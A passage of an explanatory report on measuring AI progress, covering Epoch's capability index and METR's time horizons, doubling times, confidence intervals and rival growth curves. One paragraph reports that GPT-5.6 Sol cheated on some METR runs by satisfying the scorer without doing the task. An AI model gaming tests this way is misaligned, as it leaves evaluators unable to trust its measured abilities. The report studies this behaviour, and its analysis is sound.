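
where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, through other models that took both tests.

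When a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, its predicted score is 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, the predicted score rises to 73 per cent when C is one unit above D, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three. Going from 88 to 95 per cent is therefore the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 73.

The equation does not set the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every C and every D changes no predicted scores, because they depend only on the difference between C and D. Doubling every C and D and halving every α also leaves them the same. Epoch therefore has to choose the zero and unit, and its choice has changed over time, so GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which builds a variant of the index, gives the two fixed points of the current scale as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

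Ratios of ECI values are therefore meaningless. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the index would take 10.7 years to double from 150 to 300. If Epoch had set the two fixed points at 30 and 50, the gaps between models would be the same, but the index would take 3.6 years to double from GPT-5's level of 50 to 100.

A steady rise in the index does imply a doubling time for the odds of a right answer. In the equation, each extra unit of capability multiplies those odds by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. If capability rises steadily, the odds on any one benchmark double at a fixed interval, which is shorter on benchmarks with a steeper slope.

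The intervals between ECI values have firmer support than the ratios, though Lewis doubts them too. They depend on scores following a logistic curve on every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. He thinks the broad picture would change little, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He worries more that, because designers aim new benchmarks at the models of the time, a change in how finely the tests discriminate could look like a change in the models. This matters for interpreting the change in the index's slope in 2024. The existence of a single main dimension is less doubtful, since Epoch AI finds that one capability number per model reproduces the actual scores very well.

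### Human working time as the scale

METR's researchers instead used a scale from outside the tests, human working time. Time has a true zero and a familiar unit, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task in the ordinary sense.

Kwa and colleagues assembled their original 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a financial testing program run much faster on a graphics processor. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, which METR rates at eight hours each.

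METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cyber-security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people needed 30 minutes and 120 minutes, the length is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 75 minutes, because a slow attempt raises it more. Where METR has no usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the current set.

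Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study and six times in current practice. Software gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

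### From passes and fails to a time horizon

For each model Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With logarithms to base 2, it reads

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit supplies for each model. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the chance of success is q gives the horizon at any other level:

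horizon at q = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

At 80 per cent, q / (1 − q) is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.386. The formula becomes

80 per cent horizon = h × 2^(−1.386 / β)

METR's first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, made before the task suite grew, was a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), a critique of METR's metric, gives the slope of the fitted curve as 0.40. Dividing 1.386 by 0.40 gives 3.47, so the 80 per cent horizon is 3.47 halvings below 289 minutes, or about 26 minutes. The same curve gives a chance of success for any other task length:

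| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The two horizons are closer together when a model's curve is steeper. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a slope of 0.58, they differ by a factor of about 5 rather than 11.

A 50 per cent chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chance on a particular task can be far from it. METR cites GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

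If β stays the same, doubling the horizon h adds β to the number inside σ, which multiplies the odds of success on every task by e^β. With β at 0.40 the factor is 1.49, so a model that used to succeed on a task half the time now succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Going from 50 per cent to 80 takes about three and a half doublings, or two years at seven months each. Measuring progress by the odds of success on a fixed task would give a doubling time of 12 months from the same results.

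### Whether each doubling is the same step

METR's chart gives every doubling the same height, and the logistic curve similarly assumes that a task gets harder for a model by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They start by separating the definition of a horizon from the method of estimating it. For a given model and population of tasks, let p(t) be the model's average success rate on tasks that take humans a time t. If p(t) always falls as t rises, the q-horizon is the task length at which p(t) equals q. This definition doesn't require p(t) to be a logistic curve in log time. In their alternative, difficulty is a flexible function f of log time that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. All the models share the same f, so it converts human minutes to difficulty for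 AI.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For the models in the data, a 15-minute task was barely harder than a 4-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across that whole stretch, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

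Their curves also predict better than a METR-style logistic fit. When they fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families at a time and tested the predictions on the rest, two versions of their method had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The flat stretch is therefore better established than any one model's new horizon.

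Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability directly, on a log-odds scale like the one behind the ECI, and after rescaling, their estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability on these tasks, but ability on this scale has no doubling time. The doubling comes from converting ability into minutes, and that conversion is less secure.

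Lewis reaches a related conclusion more simply, by plotting the plain share of METR's tasks that each model completes. The chart looks much like the one with a logarithmic time axis, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score. A linear rise in the score therefore becomes an exponential rise in the horizon. He accepts that this is partly a finding about the world, since METR measured the lengths of its tasks independently. But he suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this pattern. If he is right, a model that improves in equal steps of difficulty will pass tasks whose human times grow by equal multiples.

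He also considers what would follow if the horizon were ability itself. In METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on a literal reading, one version update added more ability than the entire previous history of computing. Few people would accept that, but the objection applies only to the literal reading. Task length can more than double between two versions without ability doing the same.

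### Whose time, and how reliable

The human time for a task depends on who does it. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' performance was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A model's horizon is therefore several times longer when measured in contractors' time than in maintainers' time.

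The gap changes the doubling time only if it varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues encountered such a case when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, using time estimates from annotators who imagined an engineer already familiar with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One likely cause is that, relative to the times of METR's contractors, the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks the most, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. In the algebra above, estimates that grow with the square of the contractors' times would halve the doubling time. That is about the difference seen here, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

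Counting only successful attempts can also make tasks that require different levels of expertise look equally hard. Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, raised this problem in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, he noted, and solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for those who know how, but far fewer people do. Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the metric, replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. He said other benchmarks already test rare knowledge, and models do well on them while still struggling with mundane jobs that have many steps. METR wants to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein concedes is hard to define.

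The level of success is a choice as well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that a fixed level of 50 per cent has no connection to how reliable people are. METR's own participants often failed: the logistic curve fitted to their results gives them a 50 per cent horizon of only 98 minutes, against 137 minutes for GPT-5. The post proposes to measure the longest task on which a model is still at least as reliable as the human participants. On a chart with both success curves, it is the point where the two cross. If each curve has the form σ(a − b × log₂ t), the crossing lies at

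log₂ t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

For GPT-5 that is about four and a half hours. The human curve is flatter than the model's, so people do better than the model on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones.

By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, equivalent to 80-fold growth in a year. METR's 50 per cent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period, equivalent to 3.4-fold growth in a year. Both horizons are measured in minutes of human work and come from METR's data on the same tasks.

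The 1.9-month figure is fragile because the formula divides by the difference between two slopes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a crossing point of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40 against 0.38 for the human participants, had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* warns against taking that number at face value and tries a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks rather than 22 per cent. The crossing point of Opus 4.5 then drops to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same baseline. METR considers the human success rates a weak basis for comparison because participants had little incentive to persist with long tasks. Rein mentions that people sometimes gave up early to move on to tasks where they were more likely to earn the bonus for success. The crossing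 point also has no stable doubling time, since it can become infinite when the two slopes meet, and the post itself favours fitting a curve that does become infinite. The post's observation that METR's 50 per cent is a convention is more durable than its doubling time.

Time horizons and their doubling times also depend on the kind of work. METR found exponential trends in other fields that resembled the one for software, but with horizons of very different lengths. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of time horizons when models answer without written reasoning, found doubling times of between 246 and 387 days depending on the domain, equivalent to annual growth of 2.8-fold and 1.9-fold. Even the fastest domain is slower than METR's 207 days for software tasks, but that comparison mixes a difference in subject matter with the absence of written reasoning. The spread between domains within the study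 is easier to interpret, and it shows that measuring tasks in human time does not yield a single rate for AI as a whole.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and describes the resulting horizons as summaries specific to the benchmark. The horizons depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. The exact shape of the curve mattered less in this study, since another formula, in which the chance of success falls exponentially as the time humans need increases, ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of a similar magnitude.

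### The case for human time

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on one scale. The tasks in the original suite run from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 100,000 to 1, or nearly 17 doublings. A typical benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so early models score near zero and the best models score near 100 per cent a few years later. Rein told AXRP that people who wanted to follow progress over many years used to compare successive benchmarks by judging how much harder each one seemed.

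The scale is also easy to interpret. Most people have some idea of the difference between a ten-minute job and a day's work, whereas a rise from 130 to 150 on the ECI has to be explained with examples. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is sceptical of scores but counts METR's horizons among the more natural metrics, which estimate a real-world quantity. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so task length bears on what a model's work might be worth, although METR's test tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

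The alternatives have the same faults or worse ones. Filan suggested rating difficulty from 1 to 10, or counting how many people succeed. Rein answered that a success rate depends heavily on who attempts the task, and that a failure is less informative than a success. People fail because they have never used a particular tool, because the test software breaks, or because they get bored. If someone finishes in 40 minutes, that at least shows that the task can be done in that time. METR also tried rating how "messy" its tasks were, meaning how much they lacked clear feedback and tidy conditions. The ratings helped predict failure, but Rein said people disagree widely about what counts as messy.

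The time a task takes humans predicts models' success well on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the models' average success rate. Nguyen and Fithian also judge it a strong predictor on these tasks overall, despite the flat stretch, but note that it has worked poorly elsewhere. When METR tried tasks that involve understanding videos, human time had little relation to the models' success, and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks found a weak relation too. A doubling time for horizons in such a field would describe a quantity that is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

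Measuring tasks in human time also requires a rule for what counts as one task, since otherwise anyone could lengthen a task by repeating it. METR requires the parts of a long task to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where fixing one bug exposes another. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Tasks with dependent parts are expensive to build and to time, and METR has few very long ones. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

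## How certain a fitted doubling time is

METR's estimate of any one model's horizon is much less precise than its estimate of the doubling time. It estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end is 13 times the lower. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, so the upper end is only one and a half times the lower. Estimating the range in which the next model's horizon will probably fall requires a different interval, the prediction interval, which is wider than the confidence interval around the fitted line.

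### The horizon of a single model

METR computes the interval around a model's horizon by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data it already has. Its 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. METR draws 79 families at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some families come up two or three times and about 29 don't come up at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and refits the model's success curve to the result to get a new horizon. METR repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the horizons.

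A wide interval means that the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 3.5 doublings wide to 2.1, running from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

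With Opus 4.6 the width went back up to 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate is above the earlier trend line and twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR gave a similar warning on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

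### The slope

A line fitted to many models is more reliable than any single data point, because some models land too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel. The six models in the worked example at the start scatter around their line by 0.34 of a doubling, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.00043 doublings per day. With so few points, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. The interval for the slope is therefore 0.0054 to 0.0078 doublings per day, which corresponds to a doubling time of 129 to 187 days, with a central estimate of 152.5.

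METR's own interval of 107 to 161 days, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), looks fairly tight, at roughly 20 per cent either side of 131. The range is much wider when one converts it to growth:

| Growth over | At 161 days | At 131 days | At 107 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8× | 6.9× | 10.6× |
| 2 years | 23× | 48× | 113× |
| 3 years | 110× | 330× | 1,200× |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 23 hours in two years at the slow end of the interval and to 113 hours at the fast end. The two projections differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year, 4.9 after two and almost 11 after three.

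Fits to fewer models are less certain still. In 2025 METR suggested that horizons might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, or grown 5-fold to 16-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post that welcomes the later, faster estimate, calls the earlier suggestion speculative because it rested on only six data points.

### The line and the next model

A confidence interval around the fitted line shows how far the line itself could be off at a given date. A new model will also land some distance above or below the line, so its prediction interval has to include that scatter as well. With s for the typical distance of a model from the line, in doublings, the two standard errors at date t are

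line: s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

The additional 1 in the second formula is the new model's own scatter. Both errors grow as t moves away from the average date of the data, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect further out. For the six models of the worked example, whose data end on 24 November 2025, the formulas give these horizons in hours:

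| Date | Fitted line | 95% confidence interval for the line | 95% prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 4.8 | 3.3 to 6.9 | 2.3 to 10 |
| 24 November 2026 | 25 | 14 to 47 | 10 to 62 |
| 24 November 2027 | 132 | 54 to 325 | 43 to 402 |

More data would narrow the confidence interval almost to zero, but it would narrow the prediction interval only so far. Even if we knew the trend line exactly, each new model would still fall about a third of a doubling above or below it.

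The distinction matters for Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. For that date, the six-model line gives 6.7 hours, with a confidence interval of 4.4 to 10 hours and a prediction interval of 3.1 to 14.5. METR's estimate for the model, 12 hours, is outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. Anyone who mistook the confidence interval for the likely range of new models would have concluded that the trend had broken. The comparison is only rough, because the six values predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

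All of these intervals assume that growth continues along the same straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. An interval computed from one curve does not account for the other three.

### Choices that the interval leaves out

METR's interval for the slope, a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, holds for one set of tasks, one type of success curve and one starting year. Three published estimates that change the starting year or the tasks fall outside it: 196 days for a 2019 start, 89 days for a 2024 start, and 165 days for a 2023 start on the old tasks.

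Bootstrapping can't capture such changes because it only resamples the existing data. It can omit or repeat tasks, but it can't add a kind of task that the suite lacks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. In other work, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. A suite of such tasks would give lower horizons, but resampling the present suite can't show whether it would also give a different doubling time.

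The doubling time at 80 per cent success is only a partly independent check on the one at 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found the two to be almost the same, but METR (2026) points out that both horizons come from a success curve with only two free parameters per model. An improvement on tasks that a model rarely solves can even lower its 80 per cent horizon, because the whole curve tilts to fit the new results.

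### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope, but an error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope and therefore the doubling time. Suppose METR has the right length for a one-minute task but rates an eight-hour task at 16 hours, and the error grows steadily in between. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, but METR would count 9.9. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of 146. If METR instead rated the eight-hour task at four hours, the true doubling time would be 116 days.

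METR's tasks cover a range of almost nine doublings, so a twofold distortion from one end of the scale to the other changes the doubling time by only 11 per cent. On a benchmark that covered three doublings, the same distortion would change it by a third.

### METR's check of its own modelling

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, in which one of its researchers examined how much the time horizons depend on the analysis. A mistake in METR's software prompted the study. The software was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's successes and failures, but it also applied a penalty for steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. This one made every curve slightly too shallow, and correcting the mistake lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up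 to 20 per cent.

The mistake made the trend line too steep as well as shifting it, because it tended to make weak models' horizons too short and strong models' horizons too long. The effect on the slope is small. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the newest, is lowered by a fifth and GPT-4's is unchanged, the rise between them shrinks from 6.5 doublings to 6.2, and the doubling time lengthens by about 5 per cent.

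Very easy tasks cause a more persistent problem. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, yet models occasionally fail. When a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time where the curve predicts 99.9, the fitting procedure treats the gap as a very large error and flattens the whole curve to reduce it. The flatter curve then crosses the 50 per cent level at a longer task length. The researcher showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

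The researcher therefore tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length. One gave all models the same slope, another capped the chance of success at 99.5 per cent, and several dropped the logistic shape. For Opus 4.6, the horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 per cent success and 2 at 80 per cent. Most other models' horizons changed less. Most alternatives gave recent models a shorter 50 per cent horizon than METR's standard curve, by up to 35 per cent.

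To compare the methods, the researcher left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, which suggests that METR's separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this in their own tests, where the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

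#### Public and private tasks

METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, along with their solutions. A developer could train a model on these, deliberately or by accident, so METR recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50 per cent horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning research problems, which count as long tasks. One was to train a small chatbot by reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 had never solved it, and Opus 4.6 solved it every time. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25 and 50 per cent to between 86 and 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. Opus 4.6 is also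 unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. The METR researcher thinks the high scores are probably legitimate and that the gap illustrates how much a few tasks can move one model's horizon.

#### Noise in the task lengths

METR's intervals treat the length of each task as exact, but different people's times on the same task vary widely. By the note's estimate, 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert guesses within a factor of four. The measured lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. This mainly inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

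The researcher tried two corrections. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. The second, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons grow, and extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36 per cent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks only, the corrected horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. These figures are very uncertain, since adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

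The same corrections barely affect the slope. If one adds Opus 4.6 to the six models of the worked example, the doubling time depends on its horizon as follows:

| Basis for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 144 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 151 days |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 156 days |

The horizon falls by more than half, while the doubling time lengthens by 8 per cent. The table changes only the newest model's horizon. This simplification is reasonable because noise in the task lengths had little effect on the 50 per cent horizons of models before Opus 4.5, and most horizons were similar with and without the public tasks.

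A METR researcher concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the recent horizons but leave them within the published intervals. The researcher ranks the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of these changes, often a factor of two in either direction.

### The November 2026 reanalysis of human times

The note did not examine how estimates of human times should account for people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, addressed both this and the noise in the successful attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The analyst carried the uncertainty in every task's length through to the horizons and then to the doubling time.

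Including the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 per cent. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. METR's correction for noise lowers the horizons, so it is not clear whether the published ones are too long or too short overall.

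ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. If the people METR timed were all slower or faster than a representative group by that amount, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. From the same human data, METR's note estimates that the typical spread between individual attempts is a factor of about 2.2.

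The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. For METR's 131 days, a 10 per cent change is 13 days, which would keep the estimate well within the interval of 107 to 161 days. A factor of 2.3 raises or lowers the line by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, the line would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

METR may have assigned its stronger participants to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the times for long tasks come from faster workers than the times for short tasks, which compresses the upper end of METR's scale and tilts the fitted line. In the example above, where eight-hour tasks appear half as long as they should, the true doubling time is 116 days rather than 131. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. The result of less than 10 per cent covers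 every error that the analyst could simulate, but not this one. The reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, although the code is public and others can rerun it.

### The end of the measurable range

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The strongest models now usually fail too few of METR's tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

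When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent at a task length beyond the data. The model's time horizon is then already an extrapolation, before anyone fits a trend over time. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few results from the longest tasks, which is why METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

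The problem was worse a month later, when METR published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, meaning it satisfied the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the success rate, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out gives a rate in between.

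The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of growth at 131 days per doubling. Two of the values are longer than any task in the suite, and 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest. A gap this large doesn't require an equally large difference in performance. If the model's success curve were as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, a 24-fold difference in horizon would correspond to success rates of 86 and 50 per cent on tasks of the same length. METR does not consider the figures robust. Bootstrapping would not have revealed the problem, because it takes each run's score as given.

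Such a value can also distort the slope, because the most recent model has the highest leverage among the newer points and an error that affects only this model doesn't cancel out. Whoever fits the trend therefore has to decide whether to include models at the edge of the range. Leaving them out can bias the fit too, because it removes the strongest results just when growth might be speeding up.

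The remedy is longer tasks, which METR called for in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* expressed doubt that METR's evaluation team could build enough similar tasks to keep up. On 20 November 2026 METR released an update with new tasks and new results for public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth in a year. This is just inside the fast end of METR's January interval, so it is compatible with the earlier estimate of 131 days. The difference does not by itself show acceleration, because the tasks have changed as well as the models. METR's January revision had already shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That revision also introduced new tasks, along with new testing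 infrastructure, and random noise in the runs contributed to the changes in the horizons.

The update also adds tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's old suite and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models directly on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The 3.6-month doubling time could therefore be a precise estimate for checkable work but wrong for tasks that depend on judgement.

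## Whether the data show exponential growth

The doubling-time formula gives an answer for any rising series, whether or not the growth is exponential. For example, a time horizon that starts at 60 minutes and grows by exactly 10 minutes a month is growing linearly, and reaches three hours after a year. A straight line fitted to its logarithms still gives a doubling time of 7.8 months and explains 98 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.98), the same share as in METR's seven-month trend.

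METR's figure is better evidence than the example because it covers about 11 doublings in six years. If horizons had grown by a fixed number of minutes each month from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 91 minutes, GPT-3.5, released halfway between them, would have had a horizon of about 45 minutes, but METR measured 36 seconds. This rules out linear growth but not milder departures from an exponential. If the growth rate rose steadily over six years, so that the doubling time fell from ten months to five, an exponential fit would still have an R² of 0.99.

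A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough window. On a logarithmic chart, the largest gap between a gently bending curve and the best straight line shrinks with the square of the window's length, so halving the window cuts the gap to a quarter. The scatter of individual models around the trend doesn't shrink, so in a window of a year or two it usually hides the bend.

### The rival curves

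Three alternatives to steady exponential growth come up most often. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out almost exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. A line with a break is exponential throughout but changes its doubling time at one date. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

| Curve | Shape on a logarithmic chart | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Straight line | Constant |
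| S-curve | Bends down toward a ceiling | Keeps lengthening |
| Line with a break | Two straight pieces | Changes once |
| Superexponential | Bends upward | Keeps shortening |

An S-curve is hard to recognise early on. Its growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − h/H), where h is the current value and H is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only 10 per cent, although little more than three doublings remain. At half the ceiling, it has fallen by 50 per cent and the curve reaches its inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the month before.

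### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

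They also proposed a model with two components, the ability of the base model and the contribution of reasoning, which multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

Base ability (B) and reasoning (R) each follow an S-curve in the release date t, and R applies only to models trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially for a long time. The growth rate falls as each component levels off, and the product levels off after the last one does. In their account, base ability drove growth at first, and reasoning took over in late 2024.

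The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The paper compares the fits by mean squared error, which is converted to a typical error in minutes in the last column.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
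| Product of S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

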